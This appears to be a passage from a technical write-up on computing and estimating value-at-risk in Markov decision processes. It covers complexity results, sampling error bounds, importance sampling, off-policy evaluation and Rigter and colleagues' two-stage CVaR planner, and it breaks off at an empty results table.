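In the small example, the possible totals are 0, 5, 10 and 20. The planner starts from *c*, which has a VaR of 10 at α = 0.1, and looks for the policy most likely to stay at or below 5. This is *e*, with a probability of exactly 0.9, so the VaR falls to 5. The next total is 0. The policy most likely to achieve it is *c*, but its probability is only 0.81, so the search ends with *e*.

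Xia and Pan call it intractable to solve a separate problem for every possible total, because the number of totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. That is true of arbitrary costs, but in their own test problems, rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the standard length is 50 steps, so there are at most 5,001 totals. With 10 states, evaluating a fixed policy takes about 25 million updates, while there can be as many as 10⁵⁰ different sequences of states. Improving the policy iteratively also saves time. In a related problem about the VaR of a single step's reward in the long run, with 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, their procedure took about 22 minutes, and they estimate that trying every candidate value would have taken about 103 days.

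Hau and colleagues offer a different recursion, based on their decomposition of VaR, that doesn't need the cost so far. The planner treats α as an allowance and divides it among the possible next states. In terms of costs,

lower VaR_α(C) = min over divisions of { max over s′ of lower VaR at level α(s′) from s′ }

where Σ T(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ α. If α(s′) is 1, every episode through s′ may exceed the figure, so s′ drops out of the maximum. Hau and colleagues prove the formula for one step and then extend it to any fixed number of steps.

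Their version for the upper VaR is almost the same, but the sum must be strictly less than α. Under policy *e*, the expensive place has probability 0.1, so at α = 0.1 the planner can use the whole allowance on it. Only the junction is left, and the lower VaR is 5. If the sum must stay below 0.1, a few episodes through the expensive place still count, and the upper VaR is 10. The two versions are easy to confuse. Hau and colleagues found that an earlier recursion by Li and colleagues, meant for one end of the interval, computes the other.

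The threshold the two-stage planner needs is the VaR of a policy that has already minimised CVaR. This VaR can be higher than the lowest VaR that any policy can achieve. The planner would therefore use only the part of the methods above that evaluates a fixed policy.

### How hard the problem is in general

All these calculations depend on a manageable number of different totals. Suppose an episode has 40 steps, and each step adds either nothing or its own fixed cost, with equal probability. If these costs are arbitrary twelve-digit numbers, almost all of the 2⁴⁰ histories (about 1.1 trillion) can have different totals, so a table of accumulated costs saves very little work. To find the probability that the total is at most B, the planner has to count how many subsets of the 40 numbers add up to B or less.

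Haase and Kiefer use a counting problem of this type to show how hard it is to decide whether a fixed policy keeps the total cost within B with a given probability. Without loops, the problem is complete for the class PP (probabilistic polynomial time), so it is among the hardest problems in that class. PP contains NP, so an efficient exact algorithm for it would also solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few computer scientists expect to be possible. Finding the VaR is about equally hard. A planner that can decide whether the policy meets any given B can find the VaR by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 10 checks for the 801 totals in the inventory problem. Once a planner has the VaR, it can decide whether the policy meets B by comparing the two.

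A problem belongs to PP if a fast randomised program outputs yes with probability at least 1/2 exactly when yes is the right answer. Haase and Kiefer prove that this problem belongs to PP by simulation. After adjusting the problem so that the required probability is 1/2, the program runs the policy once and outputs yes if the total is within the limit. But one run gives very little information when the true probability is close to 1/2. In the 40-step example, the difference could be one part in 2⁴⁰, and detecting it would take roughly 2⁸⁰ runs, far more than there are histories to list. Simulation therefore doesn't avoid the hardness of the exact problem, but it helps because a planner can usually accept an approximate answer.

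With loops, the exact problem may be harder still. Haase and Kiefer showed that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, which puts it in the class PSPACE. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey later placed it in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes built up from PP that most researchers believe to be smaller than PSPACE. Their proof also groups histories instead of listing them. Histories are in the same group if they use every transition the same number of times, in any order, so they have the same probability and cost. A theorem about routes through a graph then gives the number of histories in each group.

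Choosing the policy adds to the difficulty because the best action can depend on the cost so far. In an example from Haase and Kiefer, the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the total may not exceed 5. The planner then chooses between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. Always making the same choice keeps the total within the limit half the time, while taking the sure cost after a 1 and the gamble after a 3 does so three quarters of the time. Even without loops, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy meets a given limit with a given probability.

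These results assume that costs can be very large numbers written in a few digits. If the costs are small, the difficulty mostly disappears. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) gives an algorithm for a fixed policy whose running time is polynomial in the number of states and the size of the largest cost. It also shows that the smallest budget that is enough with probability 1 can be found in polynomial time, even when costs are large. The method for this case resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It starts at the goal and repeatedly settles states that have an action whose possible outcomes are all already settled. When every step has a positive cost, this gives the worst-case cost-to-go, the other number the planner needs for testing actions.

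There are too many histories to list, but that doesn't rule out computing an exact VaR. For a problem like the inventory one, a table could give the exact VaR of any policy that ignores y, and a close approximation for the base policy. Rigter and colleagues describe simulation as the simple approach, which seems a fair reason for using it. Simulation needs no grid for costs or budgets, and the planner already has to be able to run the policy.

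## Estimating value-at-risk from simulated episodes

To estimate the threshold, the planner runs the base policy many times, sorts the total costs and takes the one at the right rank:

1. Start an episode with budget y = α and an accumulated cost of 0.
2. At each step, take the base policy's action and add its cost. Draw the next state from the true transition probabilities, and update y as in the game. Continue until the episode ends.
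3. Repeat until there are n independent episodes, and sort their total costs from lowest to highest.
4. Take the cost of rank k = n(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

The last step applies the definition of VaR to the sample, since the cost of rank k is the smallest cost that at least a fraction 1 − α of the runs do not exceed. Hong and colleagues call this the crude Monte Carlo estimator in the review that Rigter and colleagues cite for it. Rigter and colleagues say only that they ran "many episodes" to get the threshold, but they later evaluated each policy on 20,000. With n = 20,000 and α = 0.02, k is 19,600, and the 400 runs ranked above it cost at least as much.

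The planner can also estimate CVaR from the same runs by using the VaR estimate as t in t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α and averaging over the runs. If this estimate is clearly higher than the value of the game, then either interpolation or the error that Hau and colleagues found has made the game's value too low.

### How large the error is

The estimate converges to the VaR as n grows if the VaR is unique. For any z, the fraction of runs with cost at most z approaches P(C ≤ z). This probability is less than 1 − α at a point slightly below the VaR and greater than 1 − α at a point slightly above it. Once the sample fractions at these two points are close enough to the true probabilities, the cost of rank k must lie between the points.

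With a finite sample, the number of runs at or below the true VaR varies by chance. If the total cost has a continuous distribution, this number is binomial with a standard deviation of √(nα(1 − α)). For n = 20,000 and α = 0.02, that is 19.8 runs, or about 0.1 percentage points of probability. Dividing by f, the density of total cost, turns this into an error in cost:

standard error ≈ √(α(1 − α)/n) / f(VaR)

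Suppose the total cost is a driving time with an exponential tail, and drives that exceed the VaR do so by 20 minutes on average. The density at the VaR is then α/20 per minute. At α = 0.02 this is 0.001, and the standard error from 20,000 runs is about one minute. At α = 0.001 the error in probability falls to 0.02 percentage points, but the density is only 0.00005. The standard error therefore grows to about 4.5 minutes, because so few runs land near the VaR. Halving this error would take four times as many runs.

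According to Hong and colleagues, the error this formula leaves out shrinks roughly like n^(−3/4), faster than the standard error, if the density is positive and smooth near the VaR. Rigter and colleagues give no standard errors for VaR, but their figures for CVaR show how much noisier tail estimates are than estimates of the mean. For the base policy in the Los Angeles problem at α = 0.02, the standard error over 20,000 episodes was 1.36 minutes for CVaR and 0.11 minutes for the mean driving time.

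The formula doesn't apply when the total cost is discrete. In the inventory problem every total is a whole number, so there is no density to divide by, and the estimate is either exactly right or wrong by at least 1. A result in *Some Comments on Quantiles and Order Statistics* (Ramachandramurty and Rao, 1973) implies that if the VaR is unique, the probability that the estimate is exactly right approaches 1 as the number of simulated episodes grows.

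An accurate estimate can still take a fair number of runs. Under *c* in the small example, the VaR at α = 0.1 is 10, and each run has a 9% chance of costing 20. The estimate is wrong if more than 10% of the simulated runs cost 20. This happens about 12% of the time with 1,000 runs and about 0.03% of the time with 10,000 runs.

### From an estimate to a bound

The sorted costs can also provide an interval for the VaR. An interval from rank r to rank s misses only if fewer than r runs, or at least s runs, fall at or below the VaR. This number is binomial whatever the shape of the cost distribution, so the planner can choose r and s without knowing the density. (If costs come in lumps, the interval is at least as reliable as the calculation implies.)

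For n = 20,000 and α = 0.02, a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 19.8, or about 39 ranks, to each side of rank 19,600, from the 19,561st to the 19,639th lowest cost. This is ±0.2 percentage points of probability, so the ends of the interval are the sample's estimates of the VaR at α = 0.022 and α = 0.018. In the driving example, they would be about two minutes either side of the estimate.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a bound for all risk levels at once. It limits the largest gap between the sample fractions F_n and the true distribution function F:

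P( max over z of |F_n(z) − F(z)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = 0.0096 for 20,000 runs, or ±0.96 percentage points. This is about five times as wide as the binomial interval, mainly because the inequality allows for as much variation in the tail as in the middle of the distribution. At the median, the binomial interval would be ±0.69 points. The planner would need nearly half a million runs to reach ±0.2 points at every risk level. With fewer than about 4,600 runs, ε is larger than 0.02 and the inequality gives no upper bound on the VaR at α = 0.02. The inequality is more useful to a planner that compares several risk levels using the same runs.

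If simulation is very slow, the planner may use Wilks's rule, which gives an upper bound on the VaR from the fewest runs. The bound is the highest cost in the sample. It is below the VaR only if the costs of all n runs are, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, (1 − α)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which takes 59 runs at α = 0.05 and 149 runs at α = 0.02.

The resulting bound is loose. If costs are continuous, a new episode's cost exceeds the highest of 149 costs with an average probability of 1 in 150, but exceeds the VaR with a probability of 1 in 50. The maximum keeps rising as n grows, so a planner that can run more episodes should use a lower-ranked cost. At α = 0.02, the second-highest of 236 costs is also a 95% upper bound on the VaR, and so is the 368th-highest of 20,000.

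### When more runs do not help

Under *e* at α = 0.1, the lower VaR is 5 and the upper VaR is 10. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is the 900th-lowest cost, which is 10 if more than 100 runs have a cost of 10, and 5 otherwise. The expected number of such runs is 100, so the two results are almost equally likely, and the estimate is 10 with probability 0.47. With 100,000 runs, that probability is about 0.50, so a larger sample doesn't make the estimate more predictable.

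It doesn't help to keep adding runs to the same sample either. When the lower and upper VaR differ, the estimate almost surely keeps moving between them forever. Feldman and Tucker (1966) examined this oscillation in *Estimation of Non-Unique Quantiles*, and Hosseini (2010) proved the result in *Divergence of sample quantiles*. The proof divides the runs into longer and longer blocks. However one-sided the earlier runs are, a long enough new block has a chance of more than 1/4 of outweighing them in either direction. Each pair of blocks therefore has a chance of more than 1/16 of moving the estimate down and then up. Because the blocks are independent, this happens infinitely often.

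The problem disappears at α = 0.05. The rank is then 950, so the estimate is 10 unless 50 or fewer of the 1,000 runs go through the expensive place, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million.

An exact split requires a coincidence between α and the model's probabilities, which is most likely in models built by hand, where both tend to be round numbers. A nearly exact split causes almost as much trouble. If the chance of landing in the expensive place is 0.101, the VaR is 10, but 1,000 runs give an estimate of 10 with a probability of only about 0.52. Raising that probability to 0.98 takes around 360,000 runs.

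The binomial interval still works here. For *e* with 1,000 runs, it goes from rank 881 to rank 919, and in about 95% of such samples the costs at these two ranks are 5 and 10. The planner can then see that the value-at-risk is still uncertain, which the single estimate wouldn't show.

Feldman and Tucker found estimates that converge to the lower end of the range, and showed that the upper end can be estimated from them. Ramachandramurty and Rao thought these estimates artificial, since every value in the range is equally valid as the quantile and the ordinary estimate stays within the range in the long run. Their objection is reasonable if the estimate only describes the sample, but a planner gets a different set of allowed actions from each end.

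One way to get a particular end is to shift the rank by more than it is likely to vary by chance. With 1,000 runs of *e*, three standard deviations are about 28 ranks, so rank 872 gives 5 and rank 928 gives 10, each with a probability above 0.99. As the number of runs n increases, the estimate converges to the chosen end if the shift grows somewhat faster than √n but more slowly than n.

### Bounds that stay valid while sampling continues

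The intervals above assume that n is fixed beforehand, but the number of runs needed for a narrow enough interval may be unknown in advance. If the planner checks the interval after every run and uses it to decide when to stop, it has many chances to stop when the interval doesn't contain the true value-at-risk.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each n, constructed so that with probability 0.95 they all contain the true value at once. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967 and gave a version for the median. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) develops versions that are much tighter in the tails.

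These methods test every candidate value x for the VaR. If costs are continuous and x is the VaR, each run's cost is at or below x with probability 1 − α. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets at these odds on whether each run's cost will be at or below x. If x is correct, the bets are fair, so the bettor shouldn't expect to profit. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the bettor's money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. The planner can therefore discard x if the money reaches 20, no matter how often it checks. The remaining candidates form the interval.

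One formula from Howard and Ramdas gives the half-width after t runs, in units of probability, for a single quantile and an error probability of δ:

1.5 √(α(1 − α) ℓ) + 0.8 ℓ, where ℓ = (1.4 ln ln(2.1t) + ln(10/δ)) / t

For 20,000 runs, α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.47 percentage points. Being able to stop at any time makes the interval about 2.4 times as wide as the binomial one. The double logarithm grows so slowly that this factor hardly changes as sampling continues. The interval also contains both the lower and the upper VaR if they differ.

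| 95% bound for n = 20,000 and α = 0.02 | Half-width in ranks | Half-width in percentage points | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial interval | 39 | 0.20 | one risk level, n fixed in advance |
| Howard and Ramdas, single quantile | 94 | 0.47 | one risk level, every n |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 192 | 0.96 | every risk level, n fixed in advance |
| Howard and Ramdas, all quantiles | 393 | 1.97 | every risk level, every n |

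The last bound is too wide to be very useful at this risk level, because its upper end is about the eighth-highest of 20,000 costs. For a single quantile, Howard and Ramdas offer a second method, which they usually prefer in practice even though its intervals shrink slightly more slowly in the long run. The user tunes this method to a sample size, and Howard and Ramdas recommend the smallest size at which the user expects to need an answer, because the bound loosens quickly below about half that size but only slowly above it.

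Confidence sequences also help choose between several policies by their VaR. The procedure in Howard and Ramdas keeps sampling the current leader and its closest rival until their confidence bounds no longer overlap. In simulations, it needed 5 to 50 times fewer samples than earlier procedures.

All of this assumes independent runs from one fixed distribution. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) drops this assumption. The distribution of each run may depend on all earlier runs, and the band covers the average of these distributions so far. Each new cost falls in a gap between earlier costs and splits it. The width of the band at a cost z depends on how many times the gap around z has split. For independent continuous costs, the number of splits after t runs grows only like ln t. The band then shrinks like √(ln t / t), slower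 than the best rate for independent runs.

A planner that simulates a fixed base policy therefore gains nothing from the extra generality. The generality could matter if the planner revises the policy or the model between batches of runs, but the band would then describe a mixture of old and new versions, and the planner needs the VaR of the policy it will use.

*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the betting idea to a Bellman equation for quantiles. It tests candidate values for several quantiles at every state and discards those with too much evidence against them. The resulting intervals are for that equation's solution, which represents the distribution at each state by a limited number of equally weighted values. The method assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, this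 range is infinite, so the method doesn't directly apply to the stochastic shortest path problem.

### Importance sampling

When α is small, few runs fall in the tail that determines the value-at-risk. With 20,000 runs and α = 0.02, the standard deviation of the estimated tail probability is about 5% of α. At α = 0.001, only about 20 of those runs fall in the tail, and the standard deviation rises to 22% of α. Reducing it to 5% would take 400,000 runs.

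Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making expensive episodes more common in the simulation and then correcting for this with weights. Suppose the planner replaces the transition probabilities T with some other probabilities G. The weight w of an episode is the product of the ratios T/G over all its steps, also called the likelihood ratio. The estimated probability that the total cost exceeds z is

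(1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{Cᵢ > z}

where 1{Cᵢ > z} is 1 if run i costs more than z and 0 otherwise. The VaR estimate is the smallest z for which this figure is at most α. The planner could instead add up the weights of the runs that cost z or less, and look for the point where their sum divided by n reaches 1 − α. Hong and colleagues report that the first version is sometimes better for small α. One reason is that cheap runs, which the simulation has made rarer, tend to have large weights, and the first version leaves them out.

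The standard error still has f(VaR) in the denominator, but the variance of w · 1{C > VaR} replaces α(1 − α). If no episode above the VaR has a weight greater than 1, importance sampling can't increase the error. Under *c*, the probability that the total cost exceeds 10 is 0.09. If the simulation raises the chance of bad luck at the junction from 0.1 to 0.5, then 45% of runs cost 20, each with a weight of 0.2. The variance per run falls from 0.0819 to 0.0099, so the planner needs about an eighth as many runs for the same precision.

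In the ideal simulation, every run would land in the tail with a weight equal to the tail probability, and the variance would be zero. This requires knowing that probability in advance. But the two-stage planner already includes an adversary that comes close to this ideal, although Rigter and colleagues don't use it for this purpose. The adversary makes episodes above the VaR 1/α times as likely, so if the planner simulates with the adversary's probabilities, these episodes all have a weight of α.

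Under *c* at α = 0.1, nine runs in ten have a cost of 20 and a weight of 0.1, and one in ten has a cost of 10 and a weight of 1. The estimate is correct as long as at least one run has a cost of 10. With 100 runs, it is wrong about three times in 100,000, whereas ordinary sampling with 1,000 runs is wrong one time in eight.

The adversary can reduce some probabilities to zero, so that certain episodes never appear in the simulation. This is harmless if those episodes all cost no more than the VaR, but the planner's adversary may not be the true worst case and could also remove episodes that cost more. A safer method is to toss a fair coin before each episode, and use the true model for heads and the adversary's probabilities for tails. The episode's weight is then 2/(1 + M), which never exceeds 2, where M is the product of the adversary's multipliers. The planner can calculate M by dividing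 the final value of y by α. For *c*, this method still reduces the variance about tenfold.

Without such a limit, weights can become very large in long episodes because they are products over many steps. Suppose that every step has two equally likely outcomes, but the simulation uses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight grows by about 4% per step, reaching 7.7 after 50 steps and more than 3,500 after 200. When an estimate depends on all the runs, the effective number of runs is roughly the actual number divided by this average. The estimate may also look stable until one run with an enormous weight changes it. Hong and colleagues require the weights to be bounded near the VaR and to have a finite moment of some order above 2 for the usual error formula to be valid.

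### Measured savings and other methods for rare events

In finance, Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin used a quadratic approximation of a portfolio's loss to decide which market movements to simulate more often (*Efficient Monte Carlo methods for value-at-risk*, 2001). For the 15 portfolios of options they tested, at loss levels exceeded about 1% of the time, ordinary simulation would have needed 14 to 52 times as many scenarios for the same precision.

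They then added stratified sampling, which divides the approximate loss into 40 equally likely ranges and takes the same number of scenarios from each. This raised the savings to a factor of 28 to 327. The gains were smaller when the approximation was less informative. For a portfolio hedged against price changes, with volatility also uncertain, the combined method gave savings of a factor of 8 to 21. It did much worse on hedged portfolios of digital and barrier options, whose value can change abruptly at a particular price.

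These portfolios involve a single period and normally distributed risk factors, so the figures may not apply to a planning problem with many steps. Planning would also need a substitute for the quadratic approximation. The value function of the game could serve, since it indicates which states lead to high costs. Using fewer runs would matter most with a slow simulator or a very small α. For the problems in Rigter and colleagues, 20,000 ordinary runs are probably enough.

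Multilevel splitting is another way to reach rare costs, without weights of this kind. The planner sets several cost levels between zero and the region of interest. When a run crosses a level, the planner copies it and continues each copy with fresh random outcomes. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and three levels divide it into three stages with a probability of 1/10 each. In the ideal case of independent stages, 1,000 runs per stage give a relative error of about 16%, compared with about 58% for 3,000 ordinary runs.

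Splitting suits episodes whose costs build up gradually, like a drive through worsening traffic. It does little for *c*, where the whole cost of 20 arrives in a single step, so a run has no intermediate level to cross.

Hong and colleagues also discuss the case where a bank can't calculate the loss in a simulated scenario exactly, which happens often, and has to estimate it by running a second simulation inside the first. Even with the best division of effort between the two, the mean squared error falls only in proportion to the computing budget to the power −2/3. Halving the typical error therefore takes eight times the budget, instead of the four times needed when losses can be calculated exactly. Planners mostly avoid this problem because in an MDP they can add up the costs of the steps.

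### Estimating from another policy's episodes

Sometimes the available episodes come from a different policy. A shop may have records of how it ordered stock in the past, or the planner may have thousands of runs from an earlier version of the base policy. As long as the environment is the same, the transition probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio, and only the action probabilities remain:

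w = Π π(a | s) / β(a | s)

Here π is the policy to evaluate, β is the policy that produced the data, and the product runs over the steps of the episode. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) uses these weights to estimate the whole distribution of total reward, then calculates quantiles, CVaR and other statistics from it. The method needs no model of the environment and still works when the policies see only part of the state. It requires the action probabilities of β, and β must have some chance of taking any action that π might take.

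The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality doesn't apply directly to weighted data. In an ordinary sample, each run adds 1/n to the estimated distribution function, but weighted runs add unequal amounts that may not sum to 1, and the data may come from several policies. Chandak and colleagues choose several key points and calculate a confidence interval for the distribution function at each, dividing the permitted error probability among the intervals. Because a distribution function can't decrease, these intervals also limit its values between the points.

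In tests that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, the bounds for quantities that depend heavily on the tail needed more data than those for the median. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, gave much tighter intervals but doesn't guarantee the stated confidence level.

The main weakness is that the variance can grow exponentially with episode length. This is especially serious for a base policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. If β chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 10 steps, only about one episode in 1,024 matches the base policy throughout. That episode has a weight of 1,024, and the others have a weight of 0. A log of 20,000 episodes would then contain about 20 useful ones, too few to estimate the VaR at α = 0.02.

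A doubly robust estimate can reduce the variance by starting from a model's prediction of P(C ≤ z) and using the weighted data only to correct the prediction's errors. If the model is good, the corrections are small and vary little, and even if it is poor, they remove the bias as long as the weights are right. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) introduced a doubly robust estimate of the distribution function for problems with a single decision. Huang and Leqi (2022) extended it to sequences of decisions in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*. They report much less variance than with importance sampling alone, and the variance reaches the theoretical minimum when the model is correctly specified. They also derive lower bounds on the error of any method, which their own error bounds match up to a constant factor.

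Hultberg and colleagues provide bands for weighted data. The bands remain valid as more data arrive, even if the weights have no upper limit, so users don't need to know the largest possible weight in advance. However, a few very large weights still make the band wide.

When the model is trusted, a planner has little reason to use another policy's data, because it can simulate the base policy directly. Real episodes are more useful for checking the model's accuracy, since none of the bounds for simulated runs allow for model error. Chandak and colleagues show how to account for such errors if their size has a known limit. If the true distribution function differs from the modelled one by at most ε at every cost, the planner widens the band by ε on each side. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.02, the true VaR could lie anywhere between the model's VaR at α = 0.03 and its VaR at α = 0.01. This margin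 is about five times the sampling error from 20,000 runs, and more simulation can't reduce it.

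## How the threshold removes actions, and what was gained

The planner estimates the base policy's VaR by simulation and uses the estimate as a limit on total cost. It allows an action only if, after taking that action, it could still guarantee a total cost within the limit. Among the policies that use only allowed actions, it then looks for the one with the lowest expected cost. Rigter and colleagues call the whole method CVaR-Expected-Value, as opposed to CVaR-Worst-Case, which follows the base policy throughout.

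### The worst-case cost-to-go

To test actions, the planner needs the worst-case cost-to-go of each state. Call it W(s). It equals V(s, 0), the solution of the game's minimax Bellman equation when the adversary's budget is 0. Leaving out the minimum over actions gives the figure for a single action:

W(s, a) = C(s, a) + max over possible s′ of W(s′)

This is the cost of taking action a now, getting its worst possible outcome, and then acting as safely as possible until the end. A one-in-a-million outcome affects it as much as one with a probability of one half.

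Loops can make W infinite. If an action may fail and leave the planner where it started, the worst case is that it fails every time. W stays finite as long as some other action is certain to lead out of the loop. Otherwise, the planner has to reject every action that could lead into the loop. *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) examines when such equations have a solution, when the solution is unique, and which algorithms find it, including another Dijkstra-like algorithm for non-negative costs.

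### The test on each action

The planner allows action a in state s if

cost so far + W(s, a) ≤ threshold

At the junction in the small example, the cost so far is 0, so the test directly compares each action's worst case with the threshold.

| Action | Average cost | Worst-case cost | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 2 | 20 | not allowed | not allowed |
| *d* | 3 | 10 | not allowed | allowed |
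| *e* | 5 | 5 | allowed | allowed |

The two thresholds are the lower and upper VaR of the base policy at α = 0.1. The planner can therefore pick *d*, which has a lower average cost, only if the simulation happens to return 10.

After an allowed action, the planner always has another allowed action until it reaches the goal. If the cost so far plus W(s, a) is within the threshold, then the new cost so far plus W(s′) is also within it for every possible next state s′. The action that achieves W(s′) therefore passes the test at the next step, and the same argument applies at each later step. If an action fails the test, some sequence of outcomes will push the total cost past the threshold no matter what the planner does afterwards. The rule therefore removes exactly the actions after which the planner can't guarantee a total cost within the threshold. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees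 in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) proves the same for a harder problem, in which the planner sees only part of the state and the user supplies the threshold.

Simulation affects only the threshold, on the right-hand side of the test. On the left-hand side, the planner knows the cost so far and calculates W from the model without sampling. If *c* can cost 20, its worst case is 20, however rarely that happens. The only sampling error is in the threshold, and it moves the limit by the same amount for every action in every state.

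The test is strict because it ignores probabilities. If *c* had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing 20, the planner would still reject it, although choosing it would cut the average total cost from 3.7 to about 1.0. The rejection is correct under the two-stage aim, which allows no increase in CVaR, because *c* would raise the CVaR from 10 to 10.009. Many users would probably accept that trade, and a weighted sum of CVaR and expected cost would allow it unless almost all the weight was on CVaR.

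### Keeping track of the cost so far

The same action in the same state can pass the test early in an episode and fail it later, when the planner has accumulated more cost. In an example from *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013), the planner can take a sure route to the goal that costs 6, or a shortcut that costs 2 per attempt and works half the time. The total cost may not exceed 12.

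W is 6 at the starting point, because the planner can always take the sure route. The first attempt at the shortcut passes the test with a worst-case total of 2 + 6 = 8, the second with 10 and the third with 12. A fourth would bring the total to 14, so after three failures the planner has to take the sure route.

This policy costs 4.25 on average. Taking the sure route at once costs 6, and trying the shortcut until it works costs 4 on average but has no upper limit. The planner thus gets most of the shortcut's benefit and keeps the guarantee, but only because it tracks the cost so far.

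Rigter and colleagues add the cost so far, x, to the state. They then solve an ordinary Bellman equation for the expected cost, in which the minimum covers only the allowed actions:

U(s, x) = min over allowed a of { C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · U(s′, x + C(s, a)) }

The sum runs over the next states s′, weighted by their true probabilities, and the equation has no adversary. The worst case only determines which actions are available, and the planner then minimises the ordinary average.

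Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) had already worked out this second stage for a threshold that the user supplies. Their paper, *Expectations or Guarantees?*, gives the example of a commuter who must get to work within an hour. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling takes 45 minutes on average and always meets the limit. Of the plans that always meet the limit, the one with the lowest average time is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. It takes at most 59 minutes and averages about 37.6.

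They assume that costs are positive whole numbers, so the planner can store every possible value of x below the limit without interpolating. If the limit is μ, the enlarged problem has μ + 1 copies of each state, including one for all totals that have reached the limit. The running time is polynomial in μ, but not in the number of digits needed to write μ. This is probably unavoidable, because they also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy can meet both a worst-case limit and a limit on expected cost.

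Rigter and colleagues instead store 100 values of x and interpolate between them. In their inventory problem, where totals are whole numbers, the threshold is below about 390, so evenly spaced values would be about 4 apart. Storing every total would take about 1.7 million entries (441 × 10 × 390), which is manageable. Interpolation is more useful for driving times. It can make the planner choose a slightly worse action from the allowed set, but it needn't weaken the guarantee, because the planner can repeat the test with the exact cost so far whenever it acts.

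### When the planner switches policies

The planner usually can't apply the test from the start of an episode. Some episodes cost more than the VaR under every policy, so W(start) is usually above the threshold and no action passes. In the variant of the small example where the expensive place costs 10 or 20, W(start) is 20 and the threshold is 10. The planner therefore begins with the base policy and waits until a guarantee is available. Rigter and colleagues give the procedure as their Algorithm 1:

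1. Start with budget y = α and a cost so far of 0.
2. Take the base policy's action and add its cost. Calculate the adversary's multiplier for each possible next state.
3. Observe the next state. If it is a goal, the episode ends. If its multiplier is above zero, update the budget and return to step 2.
4. If its multiplier is zero, abandon the base policy for the rest of the episode. Choose every later action by solving for U(s, x), until the episode reaches a goal.

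In the small example, one episode in ten goes through the expensive place and follows the base policy to the end. The other nine reach the junction, where the multiplier is 0, so the planner switches and takes *d*.

Proposition 2 justifies switching when the multiplier is zero. But the planner can also have a safe continuation when the multiplier is positive, and Algorithm 1 then misses a chance to lower the average cost. Suppose α is 0.05 and the expensive place offers two actions. Action *f* costs 10 for certain, while *g* costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The adversary multiplies the probability of the expensive place by 10, so the budget there is 0.5. At that risk level both actions have a CVaR of 10, and the base policy may choose *f*. Because the multiplier is positive, Algorithm 1 keeps *f*, although *g* would lower the average total cost from 3.7 to 3.2 and leave the CVaR at 10.

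So the algorithm doesn't always solve the two-stage problem, although Rigter and colleagues state that it does. A simple fix in this case is for the planner to switch as soon as the cost so far plus W(s) is within the threshold, whatever the multiplier is. Their Proposition 3 permits this, because it allows a switch at any point to any policy that guarantees a total cost no higher than the VaR.

### The four test problems

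Rigter and colleagues compared the base policy, the two-stage policy and a risk-neutral policy that minimises expected cost alone. They computed the first two for both α = 0.02 and α = 0.2, and ran each policy for 20,000 episodes.

The first is the inventory problem, in which a total cost above 400 means that the shop makes a loss.

The second is a betting game. The player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 units at each of 10 stages. A bet wins its own amount with probability 0.7, wins ten times its amount with probability 0.05, and loses with probability 0.25, so the average gain is 0.95 per unit bet. The player's money can't exceed 100 units, and the cost is 100 minus the final amount.

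In this game, the player can always stop betting after a loss, so the worst-case total loss for a bet of b with m units in hand is 100 − m + b. The permission rule therefore sets a floor of 100 minus the threshold, and the player may bet any units held above it. A player who has just won a jackpot is far above the floor and can bet freely for a while.

The third problem, deep sea treasure, is a standard test for planners with several objectives. A submarine moves through a grid and may collect one treasure. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6 and drifts into each of the two neighbouring directions with probability 0.2. Each step costs 5, and the end of the run adds a cost of 500 minus the treasure's value. Treasures farther away can be worth more, but the submarine has only 15 steps. If it runs out of steps, it gets nothing and the total cost is 575.

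The last problem is the drive across Los Angeles. Rigter and colleagues selected 263 of the more than 39,000 traffic sensors that California's transport department operates on major freeways. They used historical data from these sensors to build a 10-bin distribution of driving times for each stretch of freeway. The planner can also move from any sensor to any of its three nearest neighbours on other freeways, with travel times normally distributed around an estimate from Google's route service.

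To represent rare traffic jams in the driving model, Rigter and colleagues increased the probability of the slowest time on the freeway stretches by random amounts of up to 0.1, then rescaled the probabilities. The upper tail therefore depends partly on this adjustment. Times for moves between freeways follow normal distributions, which have no maximum, so a worst-case test needs a cut-off. The paper doesn't explain how they chose one.

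### Results

| Problem | α | Expected cost: base | Expected cost: two-stage | Expected cost: risk-neutral | CVaR: base | CVaR: two-stage | CVaR: risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
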